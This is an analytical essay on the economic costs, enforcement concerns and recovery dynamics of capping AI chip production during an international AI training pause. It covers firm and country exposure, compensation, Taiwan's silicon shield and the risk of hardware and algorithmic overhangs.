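Critics of the AI Futures Project's Plan A called its chip rules an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". Scott Alexander, of the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that governments already regulate many industries this way. Makers of addictive medicines such as Xanax, and the pharmacies that buy from them, register with the American government and submit to inspections. The rules create a lot of paperwork but have not turned the United States into a police state. Alexander expects Plan A to move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance, and to raise chip prices by perhaps a few per cent. He also points out that banks already monitor ordinary payments and that OpenAI staff review some users' conversations for signs of violence.

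The reply is persuasive about factory inspections, which would affect almost no one but a few large companies. It applies less well to a tight production cap. Plan A would not make AI chips scarce, whereas a replacement quota would cut output to about a sixth of its 2026 level. The resulting higher prices would make smuggling more profitable, and governments might respond with more searches and more monitoring of buyers. Alexander acknowledges that enforcing a ban can have such effects, citing the police raids and drug cartels that followed the ban on cocaine.

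The treaty draft also goes further than Plan A's chip rules by letting officials interview AI researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers. They propose safeguards such as multilateral control and narrowly defined authority, and argue that a race to superintelligence could concentrate far more power in the hands of a few people. That comparison is reasonable if superintelligence is close, but weaker for anyone who doubts it is.

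Better algorithms could make surveillance much more intrusive, because inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters and eventually ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues consider such surveillance morally undesirable and perhaps impossible, which is one reason they want to restrict research on algorithms as well as chips.

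## What the limits would cost firms and economies

Inspections would cost chipmakers very little compared with the sales they would lose under a tight cap. Nvidia would lose most of its business, while TSMC would probably shrink back to about its size in 2025. But a training pause would also reduce orders, so a cap would cause only part of the loss.

### How much the firms earn from AI

The table gives recent sales for the six firms with the most at stake.

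| Firm | Period | Sales | Part linked to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Quarter to 25 October 2026 | $115.8 billion | 93 per cent from data centres |
| TSMC | July to September 2026 | $46.7 billion | 68 per cent from high-performance computing, a broader category than AI |
| SK Hynix | 2025 | About $68 billion | About a third from HBM |
| Samsung | 2025 | About $235 billion | About 2 per cent from HBM |
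| Micron | Year to August 2025 | $37 billion | About a fifth from HBM |
| ASML | July to September 2026 | €11.7 billion | No separate figure |

The HBM percentages are estimates based on Micron's figure of $35 billion for the whole HBM market in 2025 and each company's market share that spring. They leave out the ordinary memory in AI servers, so the three memory makers depend on AI more than the table shows.

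Nvidia doubled its sales in a year and made a net profit of $65.3 billion in a single quarter. If a replacement quota cut its data-centre sales to a sixth of their present level, it would sell about $26 billion a quarter, as much as in early 2024. At its present profit margins and running costs, it would still make a profit.

Nvidia's supply contracts are a bigger problem. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing, its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter. The new total equals more than three years of production costs at the present rate, and about 15 years' worth under the quota. Nvidia could not honour these commitments, so someone would have to cancel them or pay for them.

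TSMC earns most of its revenue from business other than AI accelerators. Its chief executive said in the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that accelerators had brought in a "high-teens" percentage of 2025 revenue, or about $22 billion out of $122 billion. He expected that amount to grow by 50 to 60 per cent a year until 2029, which gives roughly $35 billion for 2026. The 2026 figure may be higher, because TSMC's total sales have grown faster than it forecast. *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report by 张 on the October earnings call, puts expected growth in total sales at 44 per cent for 2026, which would bring them to about $176 billion. If accelerators accounted for the entire increase, they would bring in $76 billion.

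A replacement quota would cost TSMC $29 billion to $63 billion in annual sales, leaving it with $113 billion to $147 billion. These figures exclude any revenue from the lines it converted and any lost sales of other chips used in AI servers. ASML would also be partly protected from lost sales, because about a quarter of its sales come from servicing and upgrading machines already in fabs.

### Which countries depend on the firms

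Taiwan is the most exposed to the limits. TSMC's operating profit of $62 billion in 2025 equalled about 7 per cent of the island's GDP. At its effective tax rate of 16 per cent, the company would owe about $10 billion on that profit, some of it abroad. That total is equal to a twelfth of all the tax Taiwan collected in 2024. Taiwanese companies also assemble many of the world's AI servers, and the economy grew by more than 8 per cent in 2025, largely because of AI exports.

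TSMC makes up over 40 per cent of the value of Taiwan's stock market, but the market can fall even when the company does well. Taiwanese shares fell 3.4 per cent on the day TSMC reported its record profit, according to headlines on Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026).

In South Korea, chips made up about 24 per cent of exports in 2025, or $173 billion out of $710 billion. Samsung and SK Hynix accounted for more than a third of the stock market by early 2026. A fall in chip profits can also reduce tax revenue. After heavy losses in 2023, during the last memory slump, Samsung owed no corporate income tax in 2024, which was part of the reason the government collected about 31 trillion won less than planned that year. But much of South Korea's chip income comes from ordinary memory, which would still sell under a cap.

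The Netherlands has less to lose, because ASML's sales of €32.7 billion in 2025 were less than 3 per cent of Dutch GDP, and part of that money went to foreign suppliers such as Zeiss. The company matters more to the region around Veldhoven and to Dutch shareholders than to the economy as a whole.

Estimates of AI investment's share of US economic growth in 2025 range from 20 to 40 per cent. Deutsche Bank warned that year that the country would be close to recession without it. These figures can overstate the contribution, because American companies import much of the equipment, and imports don't add to American GDP. Goldman Sachs's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, put the net contribution in 2025 at close to zero. A fall in the stock market is probably the larger risk, since seven technology companies with heavy AI spending or sales make up about a third of the S&P 500.

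### An estimate for three limits

The estimate below compares one year under each limit with 2026. It rests on these assumptions:

- Customers spend $500 billion on AI chips in 2026, the figure in Deloitte's *2026 global semiconductor industry outlook*, and get 30 million H100-equivalents. That is about $16,700 each, close to what a B300 costs for the same computing power. The price stays the same under a cap.
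- A replacement quota allows 5 million H100-equivalents. The converted lines then produce half a million logic wafers, worth $17,500 each, and 8.6 billion gigabytes of ordinary memory, worth $3 a gigabyte, roughly the price before the shortage. Together these bring in $35 billion.
- Companies spend another $500 billion a year on the rest of their data centres. In the first year this falls only half as fast as chip sales, because builders finish existing sites and owners install chips they have already bought.
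- Chipmakers stop expanding for AI, which removes $60 billion of investment. This is about half of what TSMC and the makers of DRAM planned to invest in 2026.
- The ten most valuable chip companies, worth $9.5 trillion in December 2025, lose 20 per cent of their value under a freeze, 50 per cent under the quota and 60 per cent under a halt. Shareholders cut their yearly spending by 3 cents for each dollar they lose.

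The total includes the fall in shareholders' spending but not the fall in share prices, which mostly reflects the same lost sales. It also doesn't include TSMC's and SK Hynix's losses separately, because the price of an accelerator already covers their work. The first row shows a training pause without a cap, assuming the pause halves spending on chips and lowers chip companies' share prices by 35 per cent.

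| Change from 2026, in billions of dollars a year | Accelerator sales | Converted lines | Construction and equipment | Shareholders' spending | Total loss | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause alone, chip spending halves | −250 | +20 | −185 | −100 | 515 | 350 to 800 |
| Output held at the 2026 level | 0 | 0 | −60 | −60 | 120 | 40 to 250 |
| Replacement quota | −420 | +35 | −270 | −140 | 795 | 450 to 1,200 |
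| Complete halt | −500 | +40 | −310 | −170 | 940 | 650 to 1,400 |

The low end of each range applies if data-centre construction falls slowly, converted lines earn more and chip shares lose 15 percentage points less. For the quota, accelerator prices must also double. The high end applies if construction falls as fast as chip sales and shareholders cut spending by 5 cents for each dollar their shares lose. All these numbers are rough, and the effect of a stock-market fall is the hardest to predict.

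Converting fabs from accelerators to other chips, such as phone processors, would replace less than a tenth of the lost accelerator sales. According to Deloitte, AI chips bring in half of the chip industry's revenue from a tiny share of its output. Most of an accelerator's price pays for its design, software and profit, and that revenue is lost when the fab makes phone processors instead. Conversion would help the factories much more than it would help Nvidia.

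A loss of $795 billion is about two-thirds of 1 per cent of the world's yearly output. In October, the International Monetary Fund forecast global growth of 3.1 per cent, so a quota would not by itself cause a global recession, though a financial panic could make things much worse. Taiwan would probably have a recession.

#### How much of the loss comes from the cap

If the pause halved chip spending, that alone would cost about $515 billion a year, and a replacement quota would add $280 billion. A freeze would add nothing, because companies would be ordering fewer chips than it allowed. If customers kept spending as much as in 2026 despite the pause, the quota would cost about $675 billion. A cap therefore costs least when the pause has already reduced demand sharply, which is also when governments need it least.

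Comparing with 2026 leaves out any growth that would otherwise have followed. If chip spending had continued to rise 1.7-fold a year, it would have reached $850 billion in 2027, so the loss in every row would be $350 billion larger. The pause itself would cause most of that additional loss, because investors are paying partly for better models. Some of the growth might not have happened anyway. Deloitte considers AI chip demand fairly safe for 2026 but says 2027 and 2028 could turn out very differently if AI earns too little, power runs short or models need much less computing.

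The totals also overstate the lasting damage. Nvidia keeps about three-quarters of its revenue after production costs. If other designers had the same margin, the $420 billion of accelerators that buyers gave up would have cost only about $105 billion to make. Buyers could spend that $420 billion elsewhere, and electricians and engineers could move to other projects. These shifts would take time, so the first year would be the worst for most firms.

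### Who would profit from scarcity

Accelerators normally lose value quickly because newer ones do more for the same money. At the recent rate of improvement, buyers can get the computing power of a three-year-old chip from new hardware for less than a third of the old chip's original price. A cap would remove much of this competition. Buyers who could not get new chips would bid for old ones, and owners could charge more to rent them out.

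The recent rise in H100 rental prices shows that a shortage of AI chips has already begun without a cap. According to CNAS, AI companies that run short have to ration use, raise prices, train smaller models, cut research or offer customers a worse product. Under a cap, they would face the same choices for years.

A scarcity premium of $10,000 per H100-equivalent would make a year's replacement quota worth $50 billion. It would also add $500 billion to the value of the 50 million H100-equivalents already in use. The five largest owners hold over 70 per cent of these, so they would gain at least $350 billion. The companies best placed to lobby against a cap would therefore get most of the windfall, although they would lose future growth.

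The price of using AI might still fall. Better software would let each chip do more work, and each task would become cheaper as long as that gain exceeded the rise in rental prices. Chips freed from training would also lower prices in the first months. After that, prices would depend on how fast demand grew. A complete halt to chip production would raise prices the most, since the stock would shrink as chips failed.

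University researchers would struggle to compete for scarce chips. CNAS reports that Congress approved $30 million through fiscal 2026 for the National AI Research Resource, which gives American scientists computing time. That would rent about 1,700 H100s for a year at $2 an hour each, or about 1,100 at $3. Large technology companies are spending roughly 23,000 times as much. A small public subsidy would help university researchers a lot, but only if the government bought computing time before prices rose.

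### Compensation and timing

Supporters of dismantling the supply chain want governments to buy out the companies. At their December 2025 prices, the ten largest would cost $9.5 trillion, almost a third of a year's American GDP, before any premium. That price would include many businesses that have nothing to do with AI. Replacing only the profit Nvidia lost under a quota would cost less, but still about $270 billion a year.

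Governments have usually paid much less than this when they closed an industry. In 2021, Germany agreed to pay four power companies about €2.4 billion for its decision to end nuclear power, after its constitutional court ruled that they were owed some compensation. The payments covered certain investments and electricity the companies could no longer produce. Governments that cap chip production could follow the same principle and pay for half-built fabs, cancelled supply contracts and workers' wages, but not for the profits shareholders had hoped for.

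A tax on the windfall from existing chips could pay for much of this. It would be hard to collect, because owners would gain mainly on paper, but governments could tax the extra rental income as it came in. The money would also have to cross borders, because most of the owners are American, while many of the factories and workers that would lose business are in Taiwan and South Korea. No treaty draft explains how to arrange these payments.

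A gradual cut would give companies time to finish contracts and find other customers. Suppose governments allowed 20 million H100-equivalents in the first year, 12.5 million in the second and 5 million in the third. That would allow 22.5 million more than an immediate replacement quota and make the stock 45 per cent larger when the pause ended. This is a large loss of safety for a smoother adjustment, so it might be better to impose the quota at once and compensate suppliers.

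Some advocates argue that governments should act soon because stopping gets more expensive every year. Nvidia's supply commitments grew by 40 per cent in three months, which supports their argument. TSMC spent $40.9 billion on plants and equipment in 2025 and plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026. According to 张, analysts expect about $75 billion in 2027, and the company plans 13 new plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad over the next few years. An agreement reached before construction starts would waste much less money than one that left the plants half finished.

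Critics can answer that acting early means acting on weaker evidence. If AI turned out to be safe, or governments found a narrower rule that worked, the early losses would have been unnecessary. Freezing production at the present level could be a reasonable compromise while governments negotiate. It would cost far less than a quota and would stop companies from committing hundreds of billions more, though the stock of chips would keep growing.

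### What people would lose besides money

Advocates of a halt openly accept a cost in the trillions because they think the alternative could be human extinction. If a cap does lower that risk, even a small reduction could justify the cost. At $675 billion a year, three years of a replacement quota would cost about $2 trillion more than the pause alone. If governments valued each of the world's 8.2 billion lives at $1 million, the quota would be worth this cost if it cut the chance of extinction by 0.025 percentage points, or one in 4,000.

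But this kind of calculation can justify almost any precaution against extinction, including ones that do not work. It also leaves out what people would gain from more AI. About 60 million people die each year. If faster medical progress from AI would have prevented even 1 per cent of those deaths, a three-year delay would lead to 1.8 million more deaths. At the same value per life, that loss comes to $1.8 trillion, nearly as much as the economic cost of the quota.

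Much of this loss would come from the pause, which would hold back better models. A cap would mainly limit how many people could use existing models, which are in high demand. CNAS reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the four months to April 2026. Hospitals, schools and small companies that had not yet adopted AI might find that earlier customers had taken the available capacity. A complete halt would also affect weather forecasting, medical imaging and other scientific work that runs on the same chips. A replacement quota is clearly better for these uses than a halt, and it also saves perhaps $145 billion a year.

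### Taiwan's silicon shield

Limits on chip production might make Taiwan less secure. Taiwanese politicians, including then-president Tsai Ing-wen in 2021, and many analysts have called the chip industry a "silicon shield". They argue that China would hesitate to attack because a war would cut off chips its own economy needs, and that the United States would have a strong reason to defend the island. If other governments limited what TSMC could make, Taiwan might worry that they would care less about what happened to the island.

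The argument is plausible but hard to test, since nobody knows how much chips matter in Beijing's decisions. China's claim to Taiwan is much older than TSMC. American export controls have also weakened half of the shield, because Chinese companies can no longer legally buy many of TSMC's best products, so they would lose less if its fabs stopped. Some analysts think the fabs make Taiwan a more attractive target, although an invader would struggle to run them without foreign parts and technicians.

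A replacement quota would probably leave most of the shield in place, because the world would still need TSMC for phones, laptops, servers and nearly every replacement accelerator. Phones alone brought in 21 per cent of the company's revenue in the third quarter (Nordqvist 2026, *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*). A ban on new fabs might strengthen the shield by stopping TSMC from moving more production to Arizona and perhaps Texas, where it is looking at sites. Dismantling the leading fabs would remove the shield almost entirely.

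A cap could also make an attack on Taiwan less likely. If Chinese leaders believed that TSMC's chips were about to give the United States a decisive military advantage, they would have a reason to blockade the island or destroy the fabs despite the economic damage. An agreement that stopped both countries from racing ahead would weaken that motive. But Taiwan could not be sure the agreement would last, and it would have given up some of its economic importance in the meantime.

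## How fast output and progress would recover afterwards

A slower recovery in production would prolong chipmakers' losses, but it would also prolong the protection against a sudden jump in computing power. Lines that made phone chips during the pause could produce accelerators again in about half a year. Dismantled fabs would need three to five years, and probably longer.

### Converted, idle and dismantled plants

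A converted logic fab would need only a set of masks to make accelerators, perhaps a set kept from before the pause. Finished chips would follow in five to six months. Fabs already move machines between processes. TSMC's chief executive said in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the company was converting 5-nanometre tools to make 3-nanometre chips and sharing capacity among its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre processes.

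Packaging and HBM stacking could take longer to recover, because those lines have little other work. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of the growth of AI-generated video, forecasts that these two steps will limit hardware growth before logic production does. If governments had dismantled the surplus machines, firms would have to order new ones. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives lead times of 12 to 18 months for chipmaking tools.

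An idle plant can restart quickly if its owner has maintained it. The Dutch chipmaker NXP takes about a week to idle a fab for planned maintenance and another two weeks to restart it. After several idle years, an owner would also have to replace worn parts, train new staff and get customers to approve the chips again. Yield would be low at first because engineers raise it by running wafers, finding defects and adjusting the process. TSMC's chief executive said a new fab takes one to two years to reach full output once it is built. An idle fab should need no longer than that if its machines still work.

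Rebuilding a dismantled fab would add two to three years of construction to those one to two years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly puts the time to build a fab at three to five years. TSMC started building its first Arizona fab in 2021 and began volume production at the end of 2024, after a delay that it blamed partly on a shortage of skilled workers. TSMC could copy a working plant in Taiwan and send experienced staff, which might not be possible after a worldwide shutdown.

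The supply of EUV machines would also limit recovery. At its present pace, ASML would need three to four years to replace all the machines now in fabs, assuming it and its suppliers had stayed in business. If they had closed too, the decade or more that Scher and colleagues expect is more plausible.

| State of the plants when the limits end | First new accelerators | Return to former output |
|---|---|---|
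| Making other chips, with packaging and HBM machines kept | 5 to 6 months | 6 to 12 months |
| Idle but maintained, with most staff kept | About 6 months | About a year |
| Idle for years, with most staff gone | About a year | 1 to 2 years |
| Dismantled, with toolmakers still working | 2.5 to 3.5 years | 3 to 5 years |
| Dismantled along with the toolmakers | Many years | Perhaps a decade or more |

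The figures for converted and idle plants are estimates, because nobody has restarted a leading-edge fab after years without accelerator orders. Lost knowledge could extend the longer recovery times further. The United States stopped making Fogbank, a classified material for nuclear warheads, around 1989 and closed the plant. When it needed more in the 2000s, many of the experts had left and the records were incomplete, and it took years to make usable material again.

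### Recoveries from past disruptions

In February 2021, power cuts in Texas forced NXP and Samsung to stop production abruptly in Austin, when carmakers were already short of chips (King 2021, *Texas power failures shut down chip factories*). NXP lost electricity, gas and water at two fabs with tens of thousands of unfinished wafers inside. When the utilities returned, staff had to check the air, inspect the wafers and test nearly 1,000 machines in each fab. Burst pipes had ruined parts of the air-handling system, so workers cut a hole in the roof and lowered replacements through it by crane. NXP restarted production after a month (Asia Business Daily, *NXP Resumes Operations at Austin Plant After One Month Halt*), but the plants still had to increase production gradually to reach full output.

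Samsung protected its unfinished wafers more successfully. Its plant reached what the company called the normal stage of production only in late March, and Verdict reported that the plant was still working back to its earlier level. Analysts had expected supply to return to normal in March, according to eeNews Europe's *Qualcomm, Tesla, Renesas hit by Samsung's Texan winter*.

Earthquakes have caused both shorter and longer stoppages. TSMC's fabs recovered within about three days of the Taiwan earthquake of April 2024. After Japan's much stronger earthquake in March 2011, Renesas, the carmakers' main supplier of control chips, took until June to restart its damaged Naka plant and until about September to regain its former capacity, even with help from thousands of outside workers.

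A planned freeze would avoid most of this damage, because owners could finish their wafers and shut down the machines carefully. But it would last years instead of weeks, so people and suppliers would have time to leave. These cases are better evidence about repairing and testing a fab than about rebuilding a workforce.

The memory slump of 2023 is closer to a production cap, since companies chose to make less. In December 2022, Micron described the worst imbalance between supply and demand in 13 years and announced cuts to production and investment in its *Fiscal Q1 2023 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks*. DigiTimes expected the three largest DRAM makers to reduce wafer supply by up to 25 per cent in 2023. I-Connect007's *Contract Prices Bottom Out in Q3* put Samsung's planned cut at 30 per cent in the last quarter of 2023.

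Memory makers brought idle capacity back into use fairly quickly. TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Adjusts DRAM and NAND Flash Capacity to Boost Prices* (2024) projected that Samsung's use of its DRAM capacity would rise from 70 per cent in late 2023 to 89 per cent two quarters later. Kioxia, a Japanese maker of flash memory, had been limiting production since 2022 and expected to be using about 90 per cent of its capacity by March 2024, according to TechPowerUp. Neither company had closed all its lines or lost most of its staff. The cuts to investment did more lasting harm and are one reason memory is so scarce in 2026.

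Most fabs were running during the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, but carmakers had cancelled orders early in the pandemic, and other customers had taken the capacity by the time they wanted chips again. AI chips could be scarce after a pause for the same reason, if phone and server makers held long contracts for the output of converted fabs. The shortage was also followed by a glut. According to TrendForce figures published by TechPowerUp, older lines, which process 8-inch wafers, ran at an average of only 60 to 70 per cent of capacity in 2024. Chipmakers that remember this might expand cautiously after a pause, even if customers were waiting for chips.

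### Growing beyond the old level

Regaining the old level of output would still leave the industry far below its former trend. If annual spending on AI chips had kept growing at the recent rate of 1.7-fold a year instead of being frozen for five years, it would have reached about 14 times its 2026 level, or roughly $7 trillion. Growth might well have slowed even without a freeze. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*.

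*Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* (Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, 2025) finds that manufacturing capacity alone is unlikely to provide more than 10³⁶ FLOP in total by 2034. This bound, which is based on a shortage of skilled people, is very loose. At a third of their peak 8-bit speed, today's 50 million H100-equivalents could perform about 10³⁰ FLOP a year. If the stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the total by the end of 2034 would be roughly 2 × 10³³ FLOP, or one five-hundredth of the bound.

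The bound would therefore not prevent a full recovery, and Negele and colleagues consider a large expansion plausible. The number may matter less than the reason for the bound, which is that a long freeze would reduce the supply of trained engineers as older ones retired and students chose other careers.

Chipmakers could shorten the delay, but only at a high cost. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that they can expand their capacity substantially in just under two years without paying extreme premiums. It also assumes that the extra cost of going faster rises with the fourth power of the speed, compared with the square for ordinary capital, so doubling the speed would multiply that cost by 16 instead of 4. These assumptions fit TSMC's expectation, reported by TrendForce, that its 2026 investment would add little output that year and only slightly more in 2027.

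### A five-year freeze on better chips

If governments froze both nodes and chip designs for five years, they would hold back a 7.3-fold gain in chip performance per dollar, assuming progress would otherwise have continued at the recent rate of 49 per cent a year. The table shows two possible recoveries, with performance per dollar set to 1 at the start of the freeze. In the faster recovery, all the postponed advances arrive within three years, while in the slower one progress resumes at its old pace.

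| Years after the freeze ends | Former trend | Postponed advances arrive together | Old pace resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 11 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 16 | 8.4 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 24 | 24 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 54 | 54 | 7.3 |
| Time to regain the trend | | 3 years | Never; stays five years behind |

For paths in between, the time to regain the trend is

years = 5 ÷ (new pace ÷ old pace − 1)

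Progress at one and a half times the old pace would take ten years to catch up.

The speed of recovery would depend heavily on whether the freeze had stopped research or only sales. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC scheduled volume production of its A14 process for 2028 and of two successors, A13 and A12, for 2029. If a freeze only on sales ran from 2027 to 2032, all three might be ready on pilot lines by the end, and chip designers could go straight to the best one.

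Even so, better nodes would bring only a modest jump. TSMC expects its A14 process to fit close to 20 per cent more circuitry into the same area than its 2-nanometre process does, and to run 10 to 15 per cent faster at the same power. If nodes contribute 10 to 21 per cent a year, five years of node improvements would give a 1.6- to 2.6-fold gain. The rest of the 7.3-fold gain would have to come mainly from design work done during the freeze.

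If governments had also stopped research, a jump would be unlikely. TSMC's chief executive said that developing a new process, building the capacity and reaching high output now takes five to seven years. Chipmakers would first finish the processes that were nearly ready, and the next ones would take much longer.

Some evidence suggests that chipmaking can absorb a delay. *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, notes that transistor density stayed on trend even though EUV machines arrived years late. But chipmakers had other ways to print smaller features while they waited, and a legal freeze would block those too. If research continues during the freeze, a recovery between the two paths seems most likely. If research stops, progress seems most likely to resume at the old pace or slower.

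### The search for overhangs in other technologies

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, searched several hundred graphs for a technology that stalled for outside reasons while its main input kept improving, and then caught up quickly. It found no good example. The search, reported in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, drew on 21 case studies of sudden progress and a database of 135 cost and production histories.

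The closest example AI Impacts found of progress catching up after a pause was the land speed record, which stalled when the Second World War began in 1939. Jet engines improved for military aircraft, but private buyers could get them only after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose very fast for two years, then stalled again without quite reaching the old trend. AI Impacts also considered the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933. It found no usable cost data, but people drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

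AI Impacts suggests several reasons why catch-up growth is rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. Biologists who stopped some genetic engineering experiments in 1974, for example, resumed them under strict guidelines. Investors and skilled people also move to other fields. An input may also improve more slowly when it loses a major customer. This would apply strongly to accelerators because AI is their main market.

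Readers have raised two objections. A commenter on the AI Impacts blog argues that the bottleneck in most of the past cases was research on the technology itself, whereas for AI it may be computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. Participants in the LessWrong discussion of the search considered the American navy between the world wars as a partial example, though other great powers' navies did not follow this pattern.

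The search is a good reason not to treat a jump as certain. It is weaker evidence that a jump won't happen, because so few of the histories included an externally imposed pause that later ended completely. The comment about computing power also supports a production cap, which would stop computing power from accumulating.

Investors' caution might also slow a jump in the size of training runs. Epoch AI expects developers to scale up training runs about tenfold at a time, because a much larger step would be very expensive and the results might disappoint. This caution would hold developers back less after a pause without a cap on chip production, because they would already own the chips.

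### Better algorithms on the same chips

A cap on chips would leave another overhang, because researchers could keep improving algorithms while hardware stood still. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, after three years the same chips could do what would have taken 27 times as many before the pause. That gain is larger than the 15.6-fold growth in the chip stock that a replacement quota would prevent over the same period.

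Newer estimates vary enormously, partly because they measure different things. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four of them. It puts the most emphasis on the one that tracks the computing power needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. The other three concern training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares earlier models with later ones that matched them using less training compute, but it has so few data points that it describes this method as quite unreliable.

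| Estimate | Yearly reduction in computing needed | Gain after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 3-fold | 27 |
| Tadepalli, pooled | 2.5-fold (range 1.5 to 7.5) | 16 (3.5 to 430) |
| Tadepalli, running models only | 3.2-fold | 33 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, median | 10-fold (range 2 to 400) | 1,000 (8 to 64 million) |

The top of these ranges is a poor basis for planning, but even the pooled estimate gives an algorithmic gain about as large as the hardware gain the quota would prevent.

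The training limits might slow progress in algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the benefit of better algorithms depends heavily on the size of the training run. An earlier study estimated a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, but the gain could be only 20-fold for tiny runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP. At the scale of training in 2023, most of the progress came from the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and much of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training data.

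This could make the overhang harder to see. If a new method helped only a little in the small runs that governments allowed, researchers might not discover its full value until large runs resumed. Safety researchers would then have studied weaker models than the method made possible.

Automated research could instead speed up progress on a fixed stock of chips. Tadepalli models this case, holding computing power and the number of human researchers constant, and finds that progress keeps accelerating in 49 per cent of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, and the model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which a training pause would restrict. The result is still a serious reason to doubt that freezing hardware would stop AI progress.

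### Releasing the limits in stages

Governments could limit the jump in hardware after a pause by raising production quotas gradually. Suppose the world has 50 million H100-equivalents when the pause ends, and a tenth fail each year. If governments lifted a replacement quota at once, and factories made 30 million in the first year and then increased output 2.5-fold each year, the stock would reach about 316 million after three years. If quotas instead allowed production of 10, 20 and 40 million in those three years, the stock would reach about 103 million.

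Releasing chips gradually would not stop developers from using better algorithms on the chips they already had. To slow those gains, governments would also have to set the limit on training runs below the old maximum and raise it gradually. After a 27-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency, a run one twenty-seventh the size of the largest before the pause could produce a similar model. If the limit started there and doubled every six months, it would return to the old maximum in about 2.4 years. Researchers would have time to study several generations of models during that period, though further algorithmic progress would mean that each doubling of the limit more than doubled effective compute.

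The limits on chip production and training need different schedules. Chipmakers have to order tools more than a year ahead, so a fixed timetable for production quotas would help them avoid both shortages and idle plants. The training limit should depend on safety results, because a fixed date would allow larger runs even if the latest models had failed their tests. Under the treaty draft, the United States and China would probably have to agree on each step. Either could then delay the easing of the limits, and the other might leave the agreement in frustration.

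Limits on research would reduce the algorithmic overhang more directly. If they halved the rate of progress, measured in doublings per year, the 27-fold gain would shrink to about fivefold. Barnett thinks some research restrictions would probably be necessary for any restraint lasting more than a few months. Research restrictions would be much harder to verify than limits on chip production, and rules for human researchers would matter less if AI systems did most of the research. They would also hold back methods that make existing AI cheaper to use.

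The timing of limits matters more for research than for chips. Governments can lower a chip quota or switch off machines, but Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. Scher and colleagues describe phasing in their agreement, and research limits that came late in that process could not undo what researchers had already learned. When ending the pause, governments should avoid lifting research limits long before training limits, or new methods would pile up unused, as chips would have.
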